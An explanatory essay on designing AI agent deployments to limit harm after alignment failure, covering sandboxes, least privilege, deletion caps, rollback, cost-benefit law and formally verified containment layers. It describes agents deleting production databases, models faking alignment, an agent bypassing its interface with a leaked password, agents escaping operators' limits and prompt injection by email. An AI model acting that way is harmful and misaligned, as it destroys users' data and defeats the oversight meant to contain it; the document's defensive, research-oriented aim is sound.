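# Designing AI deployments to limit damage once alignment has already failed

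## What it means to limit damage after an AI agent has gone wrong

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database, which it can use without a person approving every step. An alignment failure occurs when an agent acts against what its developer or user intended, whatever the cause. Much safety work aims at prevention, making failures less likely through measures such as better training or tests before release. Damage limitation reduces the harm done if a failure happens anyway. Engineers build most damage-limiting measures around the model, in its permissions, its network connections and the backups of whatever it can change.

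Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used four criteria: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, the ability to change an environment, and enough generality to take on new tasks. In practice it required write access to a computer, meaning the ability to alter or delete things as well as read them. Write access matters most for limiting damage because it lets an agent cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote.

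### Tools, credentials and a deleted table

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in ordinary software that describes the available tools to the model and scans its output for requests to use them. When the output contains a request, say to run a database command, the software runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

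Many tools also need a credential (a password, key or digital token) that another system checks before it carries out a command. That system usually checks nothing else. A database that receives a valid key and an order to delete a table will delete it, whether the order came from a careful engineer or a confused agent.

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its software. The shop is the deployer, which puts the agent to work, and the AI company that trains or supplies the agent's underlying model is the developer. Some of the bugs involve stored orders, so an engineer gives the agent a credential with write access to the customer database. The agent then treats a table of customer records as leftover test data and deletes it.

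Very similar cases have happened. In April, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor had erased a company's database in nine seconds. Three months later, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described how the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one. The agent had unrestricted permissions, and backups saved only part of the data.

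An AI agent might delete the wrong database because it mixed up two of them. It might also be following an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page it read, a trick known as prompt injection. Or training might have left the model with goals that conflict with its users' intentions, and many researchers use "misalignment" only for this last case. The database receives the same delete command in all three cases, but the defences have to be stronger against an agent that works its way around obstacles than against one that has confused two databases.

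It is harder to say how likely such failures are, but a deployer can leave much of that question open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that developers often cannot demonstrate that failures will not occur, and that no combination of methods ensures the reliability that critical uses require. It calls alignment an open scientific problem. It also reports deep disagreement about the gravest possibility, that AI systems permanently escape human control. Some experts think this is implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. The shop can decide what its coding agent may touch without taking a side in that dispute. It only has to accept that some failure is possible, which the deletions of 2026 proved. Likelihood matters when the shop decides how much to spend on protection.

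Government security specialists now give similar advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It advises them to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards mature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on contributors from 13 countries, concludes from the growing number of incidents that efforts to prevent harm are not enough on their own.

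### Before, during and after

The same argument took place in road safety in the 1960s. The American physician William Haddon, who helped change how officials thought about the subject, divided an accident into three phases in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (1967). Before the crash, drink and burst tyres make a collision more likely, and good brakes make it less likely. During the crash, seat belts and the build of the car and the road determine whether anyone is injured and how badly. After the crash, survival depends on emergency care, including whether the ambulance attendants know first aid.

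Haddon thought that preventing collisions, which he did not oppose, was far too narrow a way to reduce deaths on its own, because the human body can survive most of the impacts that were then killing people if the vehicle protects it properly. Some of his opponents held that cars ought not to crash, so nobody had to design them for crashing. Others said crashes were too rare to plan for, and he replied with an estimate that at least one American car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured someone against its interior. American law has a related rule, the crashworthiness doctrine, under which a carmaker can be liable for a design that made crash injuries worse, even if the design did not cause the crash. The enhanced injury is the part of the harm that a reasonable damage-limiting design would have avoided.

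The phases apply fairly well to the shop's agent. The time before the failure includes the developer's training and testing, and the deployer's choice of model and instructions. The failure begins with the first harmful action. The time to stop runs from that action until the agent can do no more harm, including the time people or monitoring software take to detect the problem. Repair follows. A measure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect, even if someone installed it much earlier. For example, a factory fits a seat belt years before the crash, and an engineer may set a database permission weeks before the deletion.

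If a failure has probability *p* over some period and causes harm *h* when it happens, the expected harm is *p* × *h*. Prevention lowers *p*, and damage limitation lowers *h*.

Some measures can both prevent harm and limit it. Haddon's 1967 text puts braking systems in the pre-crash phase, but a driver who brakes too late to avoid a wall still hits it more slowly. *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (Haddon, 1980) uses brakes to illustrate a different strategy, changing the rate at which a hazard escapes from its source. A rule that a person must approve each deletion by an agent is just as hard to classify. The person may block a harmful command entirely, or may approve the first few deletions and refuse the rest.

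By 1980 Haddon had extended the three phases from cars to hazards of all kinds. He concluded that people can often reduce harm without knowing exactly what causes it, and this applies well to agents. Pasteurising milk controls disease even when nobody knows which germs a given batch contains. Similarly, a shop that gives an agent no access to its customer records protects them whether the danger is a mistake, an attacker or a misaligned goal.

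### Four families of measure

**Containment** means barriers outside the model that restrict which systems its actions can reach. The usual form is a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The shop could give its agent a copy of the software and a database full of invented customers, and block every network route to the real one. If the agent then deletes the table, the shop loses only an afternoon's work. A written instruction to leave the live database alone would not count as containment, because it works only if the model follows it. Casper and Mindermann cite Tencent Cloud's Cube Sandbox as an example of stronger isolation. It runs each agent on its own operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a machine, so that a failure in one sandbox cannot spread to others on the same computer. Barriers also make an agent less useful, since an agent that cannot reach the live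 database cannot repair a faulty order in it.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The older practice in computer security was to set a user's permissions once and keep them small. For agents, Casper and Mindermann want the permissions to change with the task, with explicit authorisation for every extension. The shop's agent needs to read a few columns of the orders table to fix the layout of an invoice. It needs to edit one table, perhaps for an hour, to correct thirty wrong addresses. Neither task requires permission to delete a table. An agent can still do harm within its permissions, for example by replacing the thirty wrong addresses with other wrong ones.

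**Limits on blast radius** address that remainder. The blast radius is the set of people, data and systems that one failure can harm. Containment and least privilege also shrink it, but these limits work mainly by dividing up data and systems and capping quantities. The shop might keep each country's customers in a separate database with its own credential, or set the database to refuse more than 100 deletions until a person has reviewed them. Where agents can start other agents, a deployer can also cap how many run at once and how many levels of delegation are allowed. Anthropic's Managed Agents framework, which Casper and Mindermann cite, sets both limits.

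An agent that deletes *r* records a second, with a time to stop of *T* seconds, destroys up to *r* × *T* records. With a cap of *B* records, the loss is the smaller of *r* × *T* and *B*. At 10,000 records a second, an agent could delete 90,000 records in the nine seconds that Mallett reported. A cap of 100 records would limit the loss to that number, even if nobody noticed until the next morning.

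**Rollback** means returning a system to a recorded earlier state. A shop whose agent deleted customer records can restore them from last night's backup, but it loses any orders placed since then unless it has a separate log of them. Rollback also requires a copy that the agent's credentials could not destroy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

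Restoring an earlier state cannot undo some actions. If the agent has charged customers twice or sent them a false notice, the shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the original, such as a refund for a payment. Neither remedy does much if the agent has posted the customer list on a public website, because anyone who has copied the list still has it. For leaked data, nearly all the protection has to come from the other three families.

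Containment, least privilege and limits on blast radius work equally well whether or not anyone notices the failure. Rollback and compensation begin only once a person or monitoring program has detected a problem, although rollback also needs backups made beforehand. Haddon drew a similar line between passive measures, which require no action from the individual, and active ones, which depend on people doing something each time. Haddon thought public health experience strongly favored passive measures. The nine-second deletion suggests why the same may hold for agents, since few people could read, understand and respond to an alert in that time.

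Stopping the agent comes after the standing limits and before the repair. Casper and Mindermann define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. A stop switch halts the agent sooner but does not undo what it has already done. They therefore hold whoever controls the agent's environment, which may be the deployer, the cloud platform or both, responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary as well as halting it.

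### What different kinds of evidence can show

Judging whether these measures work takes different kinds of evidence from judging whether anyone should have to adopt them. Argument can establish that a duty to limit damage follows from premises people already accept, but not which barrier will hold. A formal proof can cover everything a model might do, including things nobody has thought of, so long as the real system matches the mathematical description. Controlled experiments show how much a measure reduces harm and how much it reduces useful work, under conditions the researchers chose; Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between test results and real use. Cloud computing and automated trading offer years of experience with fast failures at full scale, but in older and more predictable software. Observation of deployed agents shows what permissions people grant and how closely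 they supervise. Incident reports, including those from 2026 about agents at AI laboratories that reached outside systems, prove that a given failure can happen and often identify the missing safeguard. They are a poor guide to frequency because uneventful runs go unreported. Statutes and court decisions establish what a developer or deployer already owes to people harmed by a failure, and how far a court could extend existing duties to cover an agent's design.

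## The argument for a separate duty to make harm less severe

In January 1944, two men from a tug badly retied the lines of six barges at a pier in New York harbour. The barges broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. It sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after it, had gone ashore the evening before.

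In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit decided who should pay after a barge broke loose, was holed in a collision and sank while its bargee was absent. Judge Learned Hand treated the collision damage and the sinking damage as separate losses. The bargee's absence had not caused the breakaway, since the men at the lines would have ignored any protest from him, so the barge's owner could recover the collision damage in full. The owner recovered only two thirds of the sinking damage, because a bargee on board would have limited the harm by finding the hole and calling the tugs, even though he would not have prevented the accident.

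Hand decided whether the owner should have had a bargee aboard by comparing the probability P that a barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than the expected harm, P × L. Hand took it for granted that "there are occasions when every vessel will break from her moorings". He also considered the burden that precautions place on the people who carry them out. He said the barge must not be the bargee's prison, and the court required a bargee on board only during daylight working hours.

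### Two tests from one formula

Hand's inequality sets the burden against the whole of the expected harm, which is right only for a precaution that would remove all of it. Most precautions remove a part, so the burden has to be smaller than the *fall* in expected harm. Suppose a measure lowers the probability by ΔP and the severity by ΔL. Expected harm drops from P × L to (P − ΔP) × (L − ΔL), and multiplying out gives the saving:

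ΔP × L + P × ΔL − ΔP × ΔL

A purely preventive measure does not change severity, so ΔL is zero and the measure is required if **B < ΔP × L**. For a purely damage-limiting measure, ΔP is zero and the measure is required if **B < P × ΔL**. The third term matters only when a measure reduces both probability and severity, in which case it corrects for counting the same reduction in harm twice.

Suppose the online shop's agent has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost $10 million. Its expected harm is $200,000 a year. The shop can cap the loss from any failure at $1 million, improve its testing so that P falls to 0.5%, or do both.

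| | No cap ($10 million) | With cap ($1 million) | Saved by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 2% | $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| P = 0.5% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Saved by prevention | $150,000 | $15,000 | |

The cap in this example limits the harm itself, unlike a legal cap on what a company must pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the American law that has limited the liability of nuclear operators since 1957, which does not make a reactor accident smaller.

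### How far the two duties are separate

A deployer cannot work out what either duty requires while ignoring the other. A cap that costs $100,000 a year is due when P is 2% but not when P is 0.5%. The order in which a deployer considers the measures can also matter. Suppose testing costs $60,000 a year and the cap costs $40,000. If the deployer starts with testing, it cuts expected harm by $150,000 a year, and the cap then cuts it by a further $45,000, so both are worth adopting. Expected harm and precautions together then come to $105,000 a year. If the deployer starts with the cap, testing would cut expected harm by only $15,000 more, which is less than it costs, and the total with the cap alone is $60,000. So it makes sense to compare whole combinations of measures instead of judging them one at a time.

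Doing one duty well does not discharge the other. This weaker claim survives, and it is probably the one that matters in a dispute. After good testing has brought P down to 0.5%, the shop still has a duty to adopt any such cap that costs less than $45,000. Its duty to limit damage disappears only if P reaches zero or every available limit costs too much. Haddon's opponents, who held that cars ought not to crash, were in effect setting P to zero. The legal scholar Bryan Choi draws on car-crash law to argue for a similar duty.

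The two tests also require different knowledge. To justify extra testing, the shop has to estimate P with and without it, and the difference between two small probabilities. To justify a cap, it needs only a rough idea of P and an estimate of ΔL, which it can often work out from its own databases. A cap that costs $18,000 a year and reduces the loss from each failure by $9 million is worth having if P is above 0.2%. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rely on much the same advantage in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They advise governments to concentrate on where AI systems operate, what they can reach and what permissions they hold, because these can be settled while a model's abilities and inclinations remain uncertain.

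It makes sense to call the cap a duty even though its total benefit exceeds its price, because the shop may not bear the loss. Hand's L included injury to other vessels. If four fifths of the $10 million loss falls on customers who are never compensated, the shop itself saves only $36,000 of the $180,000 that the cap saves each year. At a price of $100,000, the cap is then a bad purchase for the shop, even though it benefits everyone taken together.

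In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished reducing the size of a loss, which they called "self-insurance", from reducing its probability, which they called "self-protection" (Li and Peter, 2018, *Should We Do More When We Know Less*). *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) uses "prevention" for both. The difference matters when people dislike risk for its own sake. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that a more risk-averse person spends more on making a loss smaller, but does not necessarily spend more on making it less likely. If the loss occurs anyway, someone who spent money on self-protection bears the full loss as well as that expense. A $10 million failure would bankrupt a shop with $5 million in assets, however rare such failures are. A cap on the loss improves the worst case if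 it costs less than the amount it takes off the loss.

Whether a measure counts as prevention depends on which event is called the failure. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how agents escape their operators' limits, defines loss of control as an unauthorised action that visibly changes something outside the agent and that no safeguard interrupts. On that definition, a database permission that blocks a deletion has prevented a loss of control. If the failure is the agent's attempt, as in the definition of alignment failure used here, the same permission has eliminated the harm from a failure. Expected harm is the same under both definitions. With a 2% chance of an attempt, a block that stops nine attempts in ten, and a $10 million loss when one gets through, the expected harm is $20,000.

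That study varied the pressure on agents, the state of their constraints and the opportunity to do harm across 1,800 runs. The harmful effect appeared only when constraints were weakened and the agent had a usable opportunity, and it disappeared when the experimenters restored the constraint. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) interprets this as evidence that harm needs both an agent disposed to act and an environment that permits the action. It is therefore more useful to distinguish measures that change what an agent tries to do from measures that work whatever it tries.

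*Defense in depth*, an encyclopedia entry for the effective altruism community, adds that when the risks at each stage of such a chain are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total, however small that one already was. A company that can no longer improve its model's behaviour by much may still find it easy to halve the damage more than once.

### What severity is made of

L is not a fixed property of an agent. Bengio and colleagues single out three features of a deployment that influence how severe a loss of control could be, among them how critical the connected systems are and what the agent has permission to do. For an agent that damages records one after another, the loss before any repair is, as before, the smaller of *r* × *T* and the cap, written *C* here because B now stands for the burden. Subtracting *R*, the number of records that people later restore, leaves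 the number lost for good:

min(*r* × *T*, *C*) − *R*

An agent that corrupts 600 records a minute for 60 minutes ruins 36,000. A cap limits this to 5,000, and if a backup restores 4,500 of those, the shop loses 500. At about $278 a record, corrupting 36,000 would cost $10 million, as in the earlier example, and corrupting 5,000 would cost about $1.4 million before any restoration. If the chance of failure is 2% a year, the cap reduces the expected loss by about $172,000 a year.

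The measures overlap with one another, just as prevention overlaps with the cap. This agent reaches the 5,000-record cap after 8 minutes and 20 seconds. An alarm that cuts the time to stop it from 60 minutes to 30 would save 18,000 records without the cap but none with it. The alarm helps only if it stops the agent before the cap does. A slower agent, at 50 records a minute, would ruin 3,000 in the hour and never reach the cap, so the alarm would be more useful than the cap against that agent.

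The model is crude. It treats all records as equal, though one might hold an administrator's password. It also assumes a single cap covers everything the agent does. An agent with five credentials, each with its own allowance of 5,000 records, can ruin 25,000. With only one such credential, it can ruin 50,000 if the allowance renews every day and nobody notices for ten days. For leaked data, *R* is zero.

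### Why it matters whether safety methods fail together

AI companies often describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning that they use several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the protection this provides depends heavily on whether the layers fail together. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single method.

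Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to the way companies already train models: training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. All three turned out to be vulnerable to the same five conditions:

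- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in general.
- Judging whether work is good is no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Some techniques have fewer of these weaknesses, but those with the fewest would be much more expensive for a developer or would reduce performance much more. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory. They reasoned about each technique but did not measure how often any two fail together. Still, the comparison gives a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar training methods as if they were independent.

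Their comparison covered only training and design methods. They left out monitoring and other controls that reduce harm from imperfectly aligned systems, but called these controls promising because they work so differently. That difference is the best argument for making damage limitation a separate duty. A database checks permissions in the same way whether the model making the request is well aligned, badly aligned or pretending to be aligned. A deployer who adds a fourth training method may only duplicate the protection already in place.

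This independence is not automatic. Let *q* be the chance that the cap fails given that the agent has already failed. The cap's value in the example is then (1 − *q*) × $180,000, or $162,000 if *q* is 10% and $90,000 if it is 50%. A cap that almost never breaks in ordinary use could still have a high *q*, because an agent with goals of its own may look for ways around it. Common causes of failure also raise *q*. For example, the engineer who wrote the agent's careless instructions may also have set its permissions, or a copy of the same model may be monitoring it. A formal proof could reduce *q* to zero for the actions it covers, provided the real system matches the mathematical model used in the proof.

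Doubt about *q* is costly in itself. Compare a cap that always leaves a loss of $1 million with one that stops the loss completely nine times in ten and fails completely the tenth time. Both leave an average of $1 million, but a risk-averse buyer will pay less for the second. Li and Peter proved that this holds for loss reduction in general and does not hold for prevention, where only the average probability matters to the buyer. So damage limits have to be dependable in a way that preventive measures do not. (The effect on how much to install is less clear. Li and Peter also found cases in which uncertainty leads a cautious person to put *more* effort into reducing the loss.)

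### Carelessness

A common worry about safety nets is that people who have them take less care. In the table above, prevention that was worth $150,000 a year is worth only $15,000 once the cap is in place, so a shop that cuts back its testing in response may be acting reasonably.

The cap would do more harm than good only if it made deployers much less careful. With losses held to $1 million, P would have to rise tenfold, from 2% to 20%, before expected harm returned to its old level of $200,000. The margin shrinks if the same failures also cause harm that the cap does not limit. Suppose each one also leaks data, at a cost of $3 million. Expected harm without the cap is then 2% of $13 million, or $260,000. With the cap, each failure costs $4 million, so the capped system does worse once P passes 6.5%. The objection is therefore strongest where a deployer protects its databases well, then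 becomes less careful and overlooks the leaks.

A smaller loss does not always mean less prevention, either. Insurance also narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes, yet Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and prevention can be complements, meaning that people who buy more insurance also do more to prevent losses. This can happen when the insurer charges careful customers less. A rule requiring regulators to check a deployer's testing as well as its caps could have a similar effect, but regulators can reward only the care they can observe.

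### The climb to Armageddon

A more radical objection holds that safety measures that work can make the eventual harm worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse it and let her break a few bones now than to let her fall from a greater height later.

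The version about AI has four premises. A safety failure will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors offer this as a puzzle and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as locking a door, because locking a door does not make burglars more dangerous.

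Damage limitation challenges the second premise, because a fall from higher up need not be worse if there is a net under the cliff. Cappelen and colleagues partly concede this. They don't object to ordinary mitigation unless it speeds up the development of more powerful AI, and they allow that handles on the rock face could be a great idea, because handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Their doubts are about catastrophe. They argue that mitigation depends on fallible people and devices, that even a good balance between harm and repair will fluctuate and eventually lapse badly, and that undoing damage takes far more precision than causing it.

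Knock-on effects are a fair objection to relying on rollback, but a weak one to containment and least privilege, because when those measures work there is nothing to undo. For example, an agent without access to the customer table can't make changes there that someone later has to trace and reverse.

The argument about timing is harder to dismiss. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest that mitigation may delay failures until AI is more powerful, or scatter them over a wider range of dates. Scattering raises the expected harm if harm grows at an increasing rate. If harm equals the square of the year in which failure comes, a failure in year five does 25 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year two or year eight does 34 on average. However, they do not explain why a damage limit would scatter the dates, and a delay has to be long to outweigh the benefit of a good limit. If the harm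 from an uncontained failure doubles every year, a limit that lets through a tenth of it still reduces harm unless it delays the failure by more than about 3.3 years. This assumes that the limit would still let through only a tenth of the harm from the more powerful system, which is the assumption most open to challenge.

Limiting damage also gives people time to learn from small failures. Cappelen and his co-authors define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. A good damage limit may well postpone the first such event, while smaller failures continue inside the barriers and are recorded. Prevention doesn't provide these warnings, because it works by making small failures rarer. Cappelen and his co-authors, who compare AI development to a climb, reply to the hope of learning from failure that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for each. This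 reply is weaker if the climber keeps taking short falls into a net and can study every one. But companies may not heed the warnings. They may look at a record of contained failures, conclude that the barriers work, and give their agents wider access, which could make an eventual failure worse, just as chalk can help a climber get higher before falling.

### Losses with no upper limit

The severity model needs a cap that the agent cannot get past, and for a capable enough system there may be none. Stix and colleagues sort scenarios in which people lose control of AI by severity and by how hard they would be to interrupt. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.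 In that last case, the time to stop is infinite and nobody is left to restore anything.

Even a small chance of such an outcome outweighs the other figures. Suppose that one failure in a hundred escapes the shop's cap and does $10 billion of damage. Expected harm, even with the cap, is then about $2 million a year, nearly all of it from the escapes. The cap still saves about $178,000 on the other 99 failures, so it is still worth buying at most of the prices considered here. But passing Hand's test shows only that a precaution is worth its cost, not that the activity is acceptable once the precaution is in place. Here the activity is probably unacceptable even with the cap. The remaining way to limit the damage is to withhold the access that makes an escape possible, which in some settings means not deploying the agent.

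Stix and colleagues expect limiting AI systems' permissions to become harder. They predict that economic and strategic pressure will give these systems more permissions in more critical places, until a single trigger could cause a loss of control. They also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant further permissions, which would make the people who administer a cap its weak point. But they also argue that the danger would remain even if alignment were solved, because systems could still malfunction, and this supports the case for limits.

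### The cost in usefulness

Every limit hinders some legitimate work, and B includes the cost of that lost work as well as the price of the software. A cap of 5,000 records can cost little. If two honest jobs a month exceed it, and an engineer spends $100 worth of time approving each, the burden is $2,400 a year. Keeping the agent off the live database entirely can cost much more. If the shop then has to pay someone $150,000 a year to do the repairs by hand, the measure passes Hand's test at a 2% chance of failure, where it could save up to $200,000, but fails at 0.5%, where it could save at most $50,000. The test therefore doesn't support always giving agents as little access as possible.

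A deployer's estimate of the burden also depends on what its competitors do. Bengio and colleagues report that deployers may face pressure to reduce limits on permissions and access when those limits are costly or slow to develop. Dung and Mai see the same problem in alignment, where companies have a reason to skip a method that makes their systems less capable. A shop that restricts its agent while its rivals do not may lose business to them, even if all of them would be better off with the restriction. A duty that binds every deployer removes that part of the burden.

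Until such a rule exists, a deployer might defend itself by saying that nobody else in the industry uses caps. American courts have not always accepted that kind of defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one at the time, but the court weighed the cost of a receiver against the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty.

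## What can be proved whatever the model does

A formal proof can reduce *q*, the chance that a damage limit fails once the agent has failed, to zero for the actions the proof covers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why engineers cannot get the same assurance about the model. High confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of its inner workings, and a model's behaviour comes from training examples, not from a design that anyone can inspect. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The software that carries out an agent's requests can be such a guard.

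### The model as a source of arbitrary requests

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove theorems about this software, which they call the containment layer, without assuming anything about the model. They represent the model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, as a procedure with no body that returns some request. Dafny has no information about how the request is chosen, so it accepts a proof only if the proof holds for every possible request. The proofs therefore cover a model that has confused two databases, one that is following an attacker's instruction, and one that has searched for loopholes for a week.

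For "every request" to have a definite meaning, the layer accepts only *typed actions*, which are forms from a fixed list with blanks for details such as a table's name. The shop's coding agent might have four: read a table, edit a row, back up a table, and delete rows. An action is only a request. The *boundary event* is the effect the layer then produces in the outside world, or "no effect" if the layer refuses. The policy applies to events, so a model can repeatedly ask to delete the customer table without violating the policy.

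Suppose the shop's policy is that nobody may delete rows from a table without a backup of that table less than a day old. For each table, the layer stores the time when the latest successful backup began, rather than when it finished, because the copy may lack rows that customers added while the backup was running. The shop can now check each type of action against the policy.

| Requested action | Event | Why the policy holds |
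|---|---|---|
| Read a table | A read | A read deletes nothing |
| Edit a row | An edit | An edit removes no row |
| Back up a table | A backup; the layer stores the start time once the backup service confirms success | A backup deletes nothing, and a failed one leaves the old time in place |
| Delete rows | A deletion if the stored time is under 24 hours ago, otherwise no effect | The layer checks the age before it acts |

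The policy holds at the start because there are no deletions and no stored times. Each type of action keeps the policy true and the stored times accurate, so the policy holds after any number of actions in any order. If a backup of the customer table began at 9 a.m. on Monday, the layer will carry out a deletion at 2 p.m. that day. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday the backup is 25 hours old, and the layer will refuse a deletion however the model words its request.

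### From the rules to the program

A working program is messier than a table of four rules. It keeps logs, handles errors and stores its times in some particular format. Moon and Varshney therefore write two descriptions: an abstract specification, which is about as simple as the table, and a detailed model of how the program operates. They then prove that the program *refines* the specification, which requires three things:

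- The program and the specification start in matching states.
- Whenever the program responds to an action, the specification can respond to the same action with a matching event, and the two end in matching states again.
- If the specification's step obeys its policy, the program's step obeys the real one.

Suppose a programmer stores a single backup time for the whole database. Backing up the invoices would then allow the agent to delete customer records that had not been backed up. For that deletion request, the specification allows only "no effect", but the program deletes the records. This mismatch makes the proof fail, so the shop learns of the bug before it deploys the agent.

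The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state before a step, the action, the event and the state afterwards. The soundness theorem is that if the specification satisfies Π for every possible sequence of actions, and the program refines the specification, then every step of the program satisfies Π, whichever model supplies the actions.

The proof starts with any run of the program and the list of actions the model chose during it. The program and the specification start in matching states. For each step the program takes, refinement guarantees a specification step with the same action and a matching event, and these steps form a complete run of the specification. That run obeys the policy because all runs of the specification do. The last condition of refinement then implies that the program's run obeys it too. The proof works for any list of actions, so a cleverer model does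 not weaken it.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Their policy limited file reading to one folder, tool calls to an approved list, and the number of steps to a fixed maximum. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. PocketFlow's interface had only four types of action. Larger frameworks would need more cases, which Moon and Varshney leave to future work.

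The backup rule depends on past events, and *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such rules. A rule can require that some event happened earlier, within a given period, and to the same resource. The checker refuses if information is missing or garbled, so a lost backup log would block deletions. The researchers proved in Lean, another language with a proof checker, that its decisions match the rules' mathematical meaning for every possible history. Their policies for simulated retail, airline and telecom agents contained 45 rules in 583 lines. Without the checker, agents built on five models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With it they carried out none, and when the checker also explained its refusals, task completion went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that chance could explain.

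### When an effect bypasses the interface

The theorem is about events in a mathematical model. To apply it to a real database, the shop has to assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this *effect exclusivity*. An engineer has to check this assumption because Dafny can't.

Suppose the agent can also run shell commands, and finds the database password in a settings file. It connects to the database directly and deletes the customer table. The theorem still holds because the layer never received a request to delete anything, but it did not prevent the deletion. Adding "run a shell command" to the list of typed actions would not help much. The proof could then guarantee only that the agent never uses the shell unless the policy permits it, and a shell can do almost anything.

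A permitted action can also have effects that the layer's model of it leaves out. For example, many databases can be set to delete a customer's orders automatically when the customer is deleted. If the layer models only the customer's deletion, and the customer table has a recent backup but the orders table has none, the layer will approve a deletion that destroys orders with no copy.

An agent that looks for ways around its limits will try to use such gaps. Agents at AI laboratories reached outside systems in 2026, so the shop should not treat this as a remote possibility. It can keep the database password inside the containment layer, where the agent cannot read it, and use a sandbox to block other routes. Moon and Varshney also recommend using a sandbox with their method.

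Coding agents often need a shell, which makes it impractical to limit them to a short list of actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead observes what each command does before letting it take effect. The system runs the command on a disposable copy of the files, holds its network traffic at a checkpoint, and records the requests it makes to the operating system. It translates these requests into simpler actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and uses a policy written in Lean to decide whether to make the changes real. It also tracks where data goes. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a harmless report, the system treats the report as confidential too and blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy.

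In tests on coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of honest runs on one set of tasks and 5.0% on another. Its scope excludes attacks through database queries. It can detect and block such queries, but it cannot follow data through them because their effects occur in software that it does not trace. The shop's agent would therefore still need a typed interface to the customer database.

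### CaMeL and untrusted data

Even with a backup rule in place, a stranger can use an email to persuade an agent to do something harmful that the rule permits. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by controlling which text can influence the agent's plan. Willison (2025) clearly explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

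Suppose an employee asks the agent to update the address of the customer who wrote the latest support email. A planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the new address and updates the sender's record. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The email may also contain an order to delete the customer table, but the program has no deletion step and the email cannot add one.

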